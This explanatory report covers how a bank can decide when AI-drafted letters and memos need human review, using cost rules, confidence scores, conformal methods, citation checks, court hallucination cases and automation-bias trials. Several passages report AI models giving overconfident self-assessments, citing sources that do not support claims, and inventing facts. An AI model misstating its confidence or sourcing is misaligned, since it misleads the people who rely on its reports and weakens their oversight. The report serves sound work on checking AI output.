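Let *p* be the chance of a harmful error, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the cost of a review and *d* the catch rate. Without review, the expected loss per output is *p* × *L*. With review, the errors that reviewers miss still take effect, so the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, and the bank also pays *r*. Review therefore avoids a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, and it pays when

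*p* × *d* × *L* > *r*.

Suppose a newer model has lowered the share of harmful complaint drafts from 2.5% to 2%, and reviewers catch 60% of them. (These figures, like all the bank's figures below, are illustrative.) At a staff cost of $40 an hour, a six-minute review costs $4. The bank estimates the loss from an error at $500, which covers the $180, the customer's time and overdraft fees, and the work of reopening the case. Review then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6 per letter, more than the $4 cost, so the bank should review the letters. If the loss were only $200, review would save $2.40 per letter, and the letters could go out unchecked.

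The break-even chance of error is *r* / (*d* × *L*), or about 1.3% at a loss of $500 and 3.3% at $200. A single confidence threshold for the whole bank would therefore be wrong for most of its uses. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different formula, which uses the errors that remain after review. These can include errors the reviewer introduces. If reviewers introduce errors into 0.5% of the correct drafts, and each of those errors also costs $500, the saving falls from $6 to about $3.55 and review no longer pays.

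The catch rate belongs in the rule because some errors are almost impossible for a reviewer to detect. A reviewer who sees only the letter can't tell an invented phone call from a real one, so review would achieve little however often the model invented calls. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority for review should depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about an error, as well as on the error's likelihood and impact and the cost of review. Its benchmark supports this only weakly. When reviewers could check a fifth of outputs, ranking by risk alone did about as well as the paper's method on one measure, and the method's advantage on another depended on assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

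The bank can also check part of a letter. A one-minute check that the notice of rights is there costs about 67 cents. If it catches a fifth of harmful errors, it saves 80 cents a letter even at the lower loss of $200. AI reviewers may overlook this option. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review AI-written briefs, with costs that made a full check worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. Almost every review covered either every line or none, although partial checks had some value. The experiment didn't include human reviewers.

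The rule assumes that the bank will use the draft. *The Checking Problem* (2026) notes that a tool is worth using even with full review when checking takes much less time than producing the work, as with copying fields from a form. When checking takes nearly as long as making the decision, the bank may do better without the tool.

### Where the rule fails

For some losses, any value of *L* would be arbitrary. A letter might, for example, reveal a customer's new address to a violent former partner who still shares her account. The bank has probably never seen this happen and can't estimate how often it would. It should leave such cases out of the calculation and have a person review every letter on an account with a safety flag. Lonkar treats critical errors similarly. A system must first stay below a fixed maximum error rate for each critical item, such as an amount or an account number,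 and costs are used only to choose among the options that meet those limits.

If the bank counts only its own costs, it leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose one in ten wrongly refused customers appeals, and an appeal costs the bank $250. Then *L* is $25, and review saves 30 cents a letter, which is less than it costs, so every letter passes unchecked. Including the customers' losses in *L* corrects this. But the bank still can't omit a legally required notice just because omitting it would cost little.

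An average can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Suppose 10% of customers complain in Spanish, and 11% of the replies to them contain a harmful error, compared with 1% of the other replies. The overall rate is still 2%, so at a loss of $200 the rule lets every letter pass. If the bank calculates the savings separately, review saves $13.20 on each reply to a Spanish-speaking customer and $1.20 on each of the others. The bank should review the replies to Spanish-speaking customers and fix the cause of the errors, because a process that is eleven times as likely to fail one group is unfair even when each error costs little.

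### Estimating the chance of error in one output

So far *p* has been an average for a whole use case. If the bank could estimate *p* for each letter, it could pass the safest ones and review the rest. Three common methods provide an estimate without training another model.

One way to decide which outputs may pass unchecked is to use token probabilities, which a model assigns to each word or part of a word it might write next. A low probability may reflect uncertainty about a fact, but it may also mean that there were several good ways to phrase the sentence. Many commercial providers don't release these probabilities.

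The bank can also ask the model how confident it is, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so two wordings of the same answer count as agreement.

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested all three signals. It measured how often each one ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. On hard questions answered by a small open model, average token probability scored 41% and semantic entropy 48%. Semantic entropy scored 74% on short trivia questions. It fails on hard reasoning partly because a model can repeat the same faulty reasoning every time and because the software that compares meanings handles long answers badly. Stated confidence scored 61% on a broader test with other models.

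Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. GPT-5.6-sol almost always reported confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but only about 82% of them were right. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its accuracy when the folder held only the relevant documents, but about five points too high when the folder also held many others. The real gaps may be smaller, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong.

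Both models now have successors, but a bank can't assume that a newer model is better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, yet the worst-calibrated model it tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest at the time.

Anyone who asks a model for *p* should leave *L* out of the prompt. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), four AI code reviewers estimated the chance that a piece of code was acceptable. When the prompt stated that a wrong approval would be ten times as costly, their estimates changed and led to worse decisions than estimates made under equal costs. The bank should get the estimate first and then apply the costs itself.

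### Calibration and the share that passes

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be useless. If every complaint draft scores 98%, the bank can't tell which drafts to review. A useful score must also separate right outputs from wrong ones. For complaint letters, with a break-even of 1.3%, it must separate them at the top of the scale, where the difference between 98% and 99% decides whether anyone reviews the draft.

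Hayes and colleagues built Pinocchio, a separate small model that reads a question and another model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, and it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 86% of the time.

The researchers then simulated investment analysts' use of Pinocchio. They tested it on 1,930 answers to difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Only 43.7% of the answers were correct. Pinocchio marked each answer green (reliable), yellow (to be verified) or red (unreliable). The last two columns of the table below apply the bank's 60% catch rate to each group.

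| Group | Share of outputs | Accuracy | Illustrative saving per review, *L* = $500 | Illustrative saving per review, *L* = $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 30% | 95.3% | $14.10 | $5.64 |
| Yellow | 11% | 72.9% | $81.30 | $32.52 |
| Red | 59% | 12.1% | $263.70 | $105.48 |

The sorting is impressive, since more than half of all the answers were wrong but only 27 of the 571 green ones (4.7%) were. That is still well above either break-even rate, so with a review costing $4, the bank should check even the green group. It could pass green outputs unchecked only if an error cost less than about $140.

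Hayes and colleagues estimate that sorting the answers this way would cut review costs from $96,500 to $60,244. They assumed the prices and did not measure how well analysts review. The estimate also leaves out the loss from the 27 wrong green answers. If senior analysts would have caught them all, the saving disappears once the average loss per error exceeds about $1,340.

A stricter threshold lowers the error rate but passes fewer outputs. In a similar simulation with medical and scientific questions, 59% of the answers passed when Pinocchio had to score them at 0.5 or higher, and 19.3% of those were wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, 27% passed, and 4.1% of those were wrong. An institution should always ask for both the pass rate and the error rate, because a vendor can get a very low error rate by passing almost no outputs.

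These percentages don't predict how the tool would do on complaint letters, where far fewer drafts are wrong, so a bank would have to test it on its own graded cases. For four models not used in its training, Pinocchio's probabilities were off by about 26 percentage points on average, and adjusting them with 100 graded answers reduced the error to between six and eight points. A bank whose decision depends on the difference between 1% and 2% still needs much more precision.

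### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a statistical guarantee. Suppose a bank uses a model to sort complaints into ten categories, and has 99 past complaints whose right category it knows. For each one, the bank computes a score that is high when the model gave the right category a low probability. It takes the 90th lowest score as its cut-off. For a new complaint, it scores each category in the same way and keeps every one that scores no higher than the cut-off.

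The resulting set will contain the right category at least 90% of the time. The new complaint's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the old ones, so it has a 90% chance of falling in one of the lowest 90. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce large sets.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all complaints. It may not hold for complaints in Spanish, or for cases where only one category remains, which are the ones a bank would most like to pass unchecked. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a limit on the chance that a system both answers and is wrong from a limit on the error rate among the answers it gives. The cost rule requires the error rate among the answers given. If the chance of both answering and being wrong is limited to 1% and the system answers only 20% of cases,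 up to 5% of its answers can be wrong.

A letter can't be picked from a short list of possible answers, so researchers have adapted the method. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes breaking a text into separate claims and removing those whose confidence falls below a cut-off set on past cases. This suits a list of biographical facts better than an argument, where one claim depends on another. In a complaint letter, it could also remove the reason for the refusal and leave a text that is true but incomplete. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* that a cut-off that ignores the prompt may filter too much in some cases and too little in others.

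All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case and the old ones could have arrived in any order. A new kind of fraud breaks this assumption, and a technical change that nobody at the bank notices can break it too. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small models on a multiple-choice test, with the target that the sets would contain the right answer 90% of the time. They varied the randomness of the models' outputs and how precisely the computer stored the models' numbers. The sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings were the same as during calibration. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9% and the lowest result was 50.8%, even though the models and the kind of questions were the same.

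The effect varied widely between models and tests, and larger models may hold up better. Still, a vendor can change such settings without telling its customers. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), simpler scores, such as stated confidence and agreement between answers, also come with no guarantee that holds when the model, prompt or subject changes.

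### Why average scores mislead

A high score on a respected test, say above 95%, is not enough for a bank to skip these estimates and allow direct use of a model. On the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. When a model had to be right on four runs of all four variants of a question, the scores fell to 63.0% and 92.4%, a gap of 29.4 points. Some of Claude's failures were refusals, but counting those as correct would add only 4.4 points.

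Averaged across 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every run. The other half came from questions it sometimes got right, so a single test could easily have missed the problem.

When one of the top 12 models failed on any of the four variants in a group, it usually failed on only one. A model that handles one wording of a complaint may therefore fail on another that staff would consider equivalent. These gaps won't be the same size for complaint letters, but even on text alone, the nine best models met the stricter standard on only 83% to 97% of question groups.

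An average over different kinds of requirement is even worse. Suppose the bank marks each letter on ten items. One model always omits the notice of rights but gets the other nine items right, and another gets each item right 85% of the time. The first ranks higher, with a score of 90%, although every letter it writes is unlawful. Lonkar proves that any weighted average can hide such a failure. The bank should set a separate limit for each item that matters and use the average only to choose among models that meet all the limits.

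### Earning direct use and losing it

A use case can qualify for direct use through a trial in which people check every output and count the errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The bank's validation test found no errors in 300 drafts, so the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For any trial that finds no errors, the upper limit at that confidence level is roughly 3/*n*.

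For complaint letters with a break-even of 1.3%, 300 clean drafts would be enough if the markers missed no errors. If they catch only 60% of errors, the upper limit rises to about 1.7%, which is above the break-even, so the tool hasn't qualified. Drafts in a trial therefore need more careful marking than in everyday review, for instance by two people who separately compare each draft with the file. The drafts also need to be varied. Lonkar warns that documents from the same template or supplier are not independent, so 300 near-identical refusals provide much less evidence than the formula implies.

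Requiring a perfect record can also reject good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 0.3% has only a 41% chance of producing 300 clean drafts in a row. The bank could instead decide in advance to allow one error in about 355 drafts, which gives the same assurance that the rate is below 1.3%. It must not respond to an error by extending the trial until the results look better.

Some uses can't realistically qualify for direct use this way. If every harmful error by the payment agent cost $400,000, the break-even error rate would be one in 60,000. Showing that the agent meets that rate would take about 180,000 payments without a harmful error, or nearly 190 years at 80 payments a month. The bank needs to keep approving those payments or limit how much the agent can send.

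Research teams face a similar problem when they use AI to screen literature for a systematic review, a study that gathers all the relevant research on a question. If the AI wrongly excludes an article, nobody may ever look at it again. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) proposes three levels of permission. At the low-trust level, the AI only ranks or labels articles, and people screen them first. At the moderate level, it may recommend exclusions, but a person checks each one until the AI has found a preset share of the relevant articles in a pilot. In high-consequence work, such as reviews behind medical guidelines, it may assist or act as a second reviewer, but it can't exclude an article on its own unless the team has evidence from that field and explicitly justifies the decision.

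They also cite a study in which GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles on opioid policy. The estimated rate of wrongful exclusions was zero, but the upper confidence limit was 5%, so the result is far from proof that the AI missed nothing.

The most useful idea for a bank is that permission applies only to the tested combination of model, task and material. *ARISMA* requires a new test whenever the model, its settings, the instructions or the material changes significantly. It also requires one when the model misses a known article, its output is unstable or the rate of human overrides rises. Moghaddam and Alipour based the framework on published studies and consultations with 21 specialists, but did not test whether teams that follow it make fewer mistakes.

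Their levels combine how well the AI has performed with how much is at stake, but a bank should record the two separately. The complaint replies would then stay in Tier 3 even after they qualified for direct use, and Tier 3 could require a longer trial before direct use and larger samples afterwards.

Once the letters go out unchecked, the bank could still have someone mark 50 a week, chosen at random. Even an acceptable tool makes some errors, so the bank shouldn't withdraw permission at the first one, but it could set the limit at five in 200 marked letters. A tool with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of reaching that limit in a given set of 200, and one with a 3% error rate has about a 70% chance. If the model version or the instructions change, the bank should end direct use immediately, even if no errors have appeared, and send every letter to a reviewer until the tool passes another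 trial.

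## Requiring sources: what a citation check catches and misses

Tracing a letter's claims to the file usually takes less time than a full review, because the checker reads only the passages the letter relies on. But a citation can be sound in one respect and still fail in another, so "the draft must have sources" is too vague a rule. A citation check consists of five tests.

Suppose the bank's draft tells a customer that her own phone approved the disputed transfer, and cites page 4 of the investigation file.

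| Test | How the letter could fail | What software can do | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The file has no page 4 | Look it up | Very little, if the records are complete |
| It supports the claim | Page 4 records a login, not an approval | Flag likely mismatches | Reading the passage |
| It is authoritative and current | Page 4 is an early note that the investigator later corrected | Compare dates and versions | Judging which record settles the point |
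| It was the real basis of the answer | The employee refused the claim for another reason | Log which documents the model received | Comparing the letter with the logged decision |
| Nothing important is missing | The letter omits the notice of rights | Look for fixed items | Noticing a gap that no checklist anticipated |

### How often citations fail

Invented sources are the best-known failure and the easiest to catch. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten models and research agents (systems that search the web in many steps and write a report). Between 3% and 13% of the addresses had probably never existed, since they led nowhere and the Internet Archive had no copy.

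The researchers then gave three models a small program for testing links and let them correct their own citations. Dead links fell from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. A smaller model did worse because it kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected.

A working link is weak evidence that a source supports the claim, though. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. Links from the leading commercial models worked at least 94% of the time, and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the specific claim only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. The AI judge scoring the results counted uncertain cases as failures, and an unsupported claim may still be true. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

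When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from two to 150, the share of citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A long list of references is therefore no reason to relax the check.

Human judges have also found serious problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists assessed AI assistants' answers to news questions. The study covered 2,709 answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. It reported significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. Gemini's rate was 72% and each of the others was below 25%, so the 31% average describes none of them well.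 The study followed a smaller BBC study from February 2025, and the products have changed again since.

Two earlier studies found that access to real documents doesn't solve the problem. SourceCheckup, a 2025 study of medical answers, found that about 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made with web search were not supported by the sources it cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. The models in both studies are now old, and invented sources have since become much easier to keep out, but the 2026 results suggest that sources still don't reliably support the claims they are cited for.

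Software can also help judge whether a source supports a claim. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources, many of them deliberately faulty. Human reviewers checked the answer key and found that only 115 of the sources supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 score, a measure that penalizes both accepting bad citations and rejecting good ones, but the difference between its 0.75 and the other models' scores was not statistically significant.

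If Opus made equal numbers of the two kinds of error, it accepted about 29 of the 509 bad citations (6%) and rejected about 29 of the 115 good ones (25%). If the bank checked 1,000 citations, 50 of them unsupported (again, illustrative figures), then at those rates about three bad citations would get through and staff would have to read nearly 300 flagged ones, most of them sound. That is still far less work than reading all 1,000. The rates would differ for real letters, because the researchers planted many of the errors in their test.

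### Whether the source was the real basis

A model can also cite a suitable source for a claim it got from somewhere else. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that whether it added a citation depended heavily on matching names between the question and the document. Larger models may work differently.

In research agents, the link between claim and source often breaks as text passes from one model to another. Typically one agent searches, another writes notes and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, only 3.8% of passages copied from single documents had a problem, but 70.8% of sentences in the research notes lacked support or had incomplete citations. These figures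 come from an AI judge, which matched the human verdict exactly on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

The researchers gave the orchestrator the original passages instead of another agent's notes, and told it not to use information that arrived without a source. These two partial remedies raised the share of claims with supporting citations by about five percentage points.

If a source supports a plain fact, how the model arrived at that fact hardly matters. But when a letter gives reasons for a decision, the actual basis matters. If an employee refused a customer's claim because she reported it too late, a letter that gives her phone as the reason is misleading, even if the cited page supports everything the letter says about the phone. Staff can compare the letter's reason with the one in the decision log. To check a model's own answer, the bank can remove the cited document and run the question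 again. If the model makes the same statement but cites a different source, the first source probably wasn't its basis.

### Why the duty to verify didn't protect the courts

Courts provide the best public record of citation failures because opponents look for errors and judges write about them. The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 so far in the fourth.

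These figures leave out fabrications that nobody noticed. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered, and nobody has a good count of how many filings use AI. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Britain has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In November 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quoted a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent, which apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search.

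American lawyers had a duty to check their filings before generative AI. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion issued in July 2024, applied existing professional duties to generative AI. It asks lawyers to verify outputs to a degree that suits the tool and the task, and lets them check less if the tool is made for legal work and experience gives good reason to rely on it. That allowance looks generous given how often the specialist tools failed in the Stanford study.

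The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* shows how little a general duty can achieve. The plaintiffs filed a brief in January 2026, and five days later their opponents pointed out fabricated quotations and hallucinated legal propositions in it, according to the Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer responsible chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

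Judges' own offices have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. Neither office had a step that blocked a draft from going out before that review.

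The duty to verify has several weaknesses as a gating rule. It makes someone responsible for the filing but doesn't specify what they must read. A signature looks the same whether the signer has read every case or none. Reading 30 cases at ten minutes each also takes five hours, which is much of the time the lawyer hoped to save. The duty in Opinion 512 doesn't cover people without lawyers. Still, the database can't show how many invented cases the duty kept out of court.

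When citation-checking software works properly, lawyers need to worry less about whether a case exists than about errors the software can't catch. Free Law Project, the nonprofit for which Hicks writes, has a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records, but it can't tell whether a real case supports the argument. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) rejected a motion that cited a real decision for a point about discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) that the decision never addressed. Lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how courts treat earlier cases, to find out whether a later court has overturned a decision. Finding a weak or missing argument takes a lawyer who knows the client's case.

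Courts have mostly responded with more certification and punishment. After the 2025 motion, the Delaware court issued an *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* for that litigant's later filings. The American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes another case, in which the court made the offending side pay costs and had its decision sent to legal ethics committees. Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026) reports that an Ohio federal judge held two lawyers in contempt in February 2026, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline. Other judges have been more lenient. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge sitting in Delaware, accepted a lawyer's explanation in August and only warned him.

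One state's new court rule is more specific. UNC Law Library reports that filers there must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited." This covers the first two tests, but the court still relies on the filer's word.

It isn't clear that any of this caused the decline in 2026. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. Being caught doesn't reliably change habits either. In a June article for Techdirt, Masnick described lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. Courts might do better to check automatically that cited sources exist when a document arrives, and to require the filer to attach the passage behind each legal proposition. The filer would then have to find the passage before filing, and an opponent could check it in a minute or two.

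### Figures that appear in no source

A calculation can be wrong even when every number that goes into it is correctly cited. Suppose a credit memo correctly cites an applicant's annual cash flow of $90,000 and loan payments of $60,000, then states that cash flow covers the payments 1.8 times. The correct ratio is 1.5, which doesn't appear on either cited page.

Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, proposes that such numbers trace to a deterministic computation, one that always gives the same result from the same inputs. The model can find the $90,000 and the $60,000, but ordinary code should do the division. The bank can then store the inputs and formula with the memo so that anyone can rerun the calculation.

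A fixed calculation can still be wrong, as JPMorgan's spreadsheet formula was. The inputs may also be unsuitable. If $30,000 of the cash flow came from selling a van, the rest is just enough to cover the business's payments. The code will count such sales unless someone has written it to exclude them, so a reader who understands lending has to check what went into the figure.

The score itself rates a finished piece of work from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions:

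- factual accuracy
- evidence traceability
- numerical consistency
- workflow completeness
- source discipline, which means adding nothing the sources don't support
- decision usefulness
- reviewability

For high-stakes regulated work, Ahuja suggests requiring an average score of at least 4, with no dimension below 3. The minimum is the more useful requirement because a high average can include a low score on one dimension.

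The threshold of 4 isn't ready to be the only test an output must pass. Ahuja used four AI judges and no human raters to score 104 outputs, and shortened long documents, so errors deep in a prospectus went untested. GPT-5.5 graded about 0.7 points more strictly than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on average, so the same memo could score 4.3 with Claude and 3.6 with GPT-5.5. Before using 4 as a cut-off, a bank would need to use the same judge each time and compare its scores with those of experienced lenders.

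### Whether anyone opens the source

A citation requirement relies on someone reading the source, but experiments suggest that the presence of a citation can reassure people enough that they don't read it.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomized experiment with 4,927 Americans. Adding reference links to AI search answers made people trust the answers more, and it made no difference whether the links were valid. The experiment measured stated trust and willingness to share an answer, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted on a false answer.

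*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment with 303 people, in which even randomly chosen citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Perhaps a link on the wrong subject is easier to recognize than a plausible invented one. People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, even though hovering over the number to see the address counted as a check.

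Professional readers also check citations selectively. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented ones appeared in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. The 12 peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) generally considered citations less critical than other parts of a paper and chose which to check.

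People are more likely to check sources when the evidence is close at hand. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. The participants had been asked to check the answers, and office staff in a hurry may not see that as their job, but the result suggests that people don't inevitably neglect sources.

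What employees see on the screen also affects how well they check a claim. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers. People who saw retrieved passages worked faster than those who saw the full document, with similar quality. People who saw an AI explanation of whether the source supported the claim were also fast, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. The bank should therefore show the relevant passage from the file beside each claim and hide any AI verdict until the employee has recorded their own.

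### When a citation gate is enough

A citation check can be enough on its own when the answer is a short factual claim, one current and authoritative source is enough to confirm it, and the person relying on it reads the cited passage. For example, a bank employee who asks how long the bank has to investigate a dispute can read the relevant line of the current procedure in seconds. If the answer leaves something out, the employee will probably see the missing detail in the same paragraph.

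A citation check is not enough for a letter refusing a claim, or for a credit memo that draws a judgment from many documents. Every sentence in either could have a good source while the conclusion is unfair or a decisive fact is missing. A rule that only requires citations to be present is inadequate at any tier, and may be worse than no rule, because it adds to readers' confidence without removing any errors.

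If an employee needs 30 seconds to compare each of a complaint letter's five factual claims with its cited passage, the gate costs about $1.67 a letter. If 2% of drafts contain a harmful error and each error costs $500, the expected loss without the gate is $10 a letter. Under the cost rule, the gate is then worth using if it catches more than one in six harmful errors.

Suppose 1,000 letters contain 20 harmful errors, of which ten are unsupported claims and ten are omissions. If employees catch six of the unsupported claims, the gate saves $3 a letter and is well worth having. But 14 errors remain, and ten of them are omissions, which employees would not find by checking the citations more carefully. The one-minute check for the notice of rights would catch some of the omissions, but finding the rest requires a reviewer who starts from the file instead of the letter.

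## Independent review: who checks, and how often errors are caught

A reviewer who starts from the investigation file can catch omissions that a citation check misses, but adding a reviewer doesn't guarantee an effective review. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, warns that keeping a human in the loop relies on people reviewing AI content effectively and consistently, and that they don't always do so.

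Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning. They conclude that substantive review requires evidence, information about uncertainty, the retrieved citations and clear criteria. Five choices largely determine which kind of review the bank's complaint replies get.

| Choice | Tends toward sign-off | Tends toward a real check |
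|---|---|---|
| When the reviewer forms a view | After reading the draft | Before reading it, from the file |
| What the reviewer sees | The draft alone | The draft, account record, investigation file and logged decision |
| How long the reviewer has | Whatever the day's volume leaves | As long as a careful check takes |
| What a rejection costs the reviewer | A long form and a missed target | No more than an approval |
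| Who reviews | Whoever is free | Someone who could have decided the claim |

Most of the evidence on these choices comes from medicine, and much of it from simulations.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to follow a system's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system didn't point it out. For example, a complaint reviewer could accept an invented phone call as real or overlook a missing notice of rights.

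In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomized trial of how physicians respond to wrong advice. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

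The physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, and sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (2025). Those given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

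Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. They have a point, because both groups had the same tool and differed only in whether its advice was right. A physician who reads a false statement in a textbook may also reach the wrong diagnosis. A trial could isolate automation bias by giving another group the same false advice under a colleague's name and comparing how carefully each group checked it.

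The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from one group not getting good advice. Other studies suggest that wrong advice is itself harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below baseline. *From model failure to system harm* summarizes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Neither study appears to have used a language model, and neither shows that people believed the advice because it came from a machine.

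The objection matters to a bank because the two explanations call for different remedies. If reviewers accept an invented phone call because they can't see the call log, the bank should show them the log. If they have the log but don't open it, the bank has to change how they work.

The same Pakistani university, Lahore University of Management Sciences, registered a follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Physicians in the treatment group first see how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, then see a color-coded confidence signal beside each recommendation, such as red for low confidence. The control group gets the recommendations without these aids, and half the recommendations contain deliberate errors. The study was still listed as recruiting in March 2026, with a planned sample of 50.

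A good result would show that physicians heed a warning, but not that a model can give one when it is needed. A misplaced green signal could make reviewers less careful, which is a real risk with overconfident models such as GPT-5.6-sol, which Sánchez tested.

### Why some reviews catch far more than others

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues resembles the case of the bank's complaint letters more closely. Physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some with planted errors, and sent some of the faulty drafts unedited. According to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors and did about as badly with omissions as with false statements.

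That is much lower than the 60% catch rate in the bank's illustrative figures. If the bank's reviewers caught only 30% of harmful errors, they would miss 14 of the 20 in every 1,000 letters. Each review would save $3 on average but cost $4.

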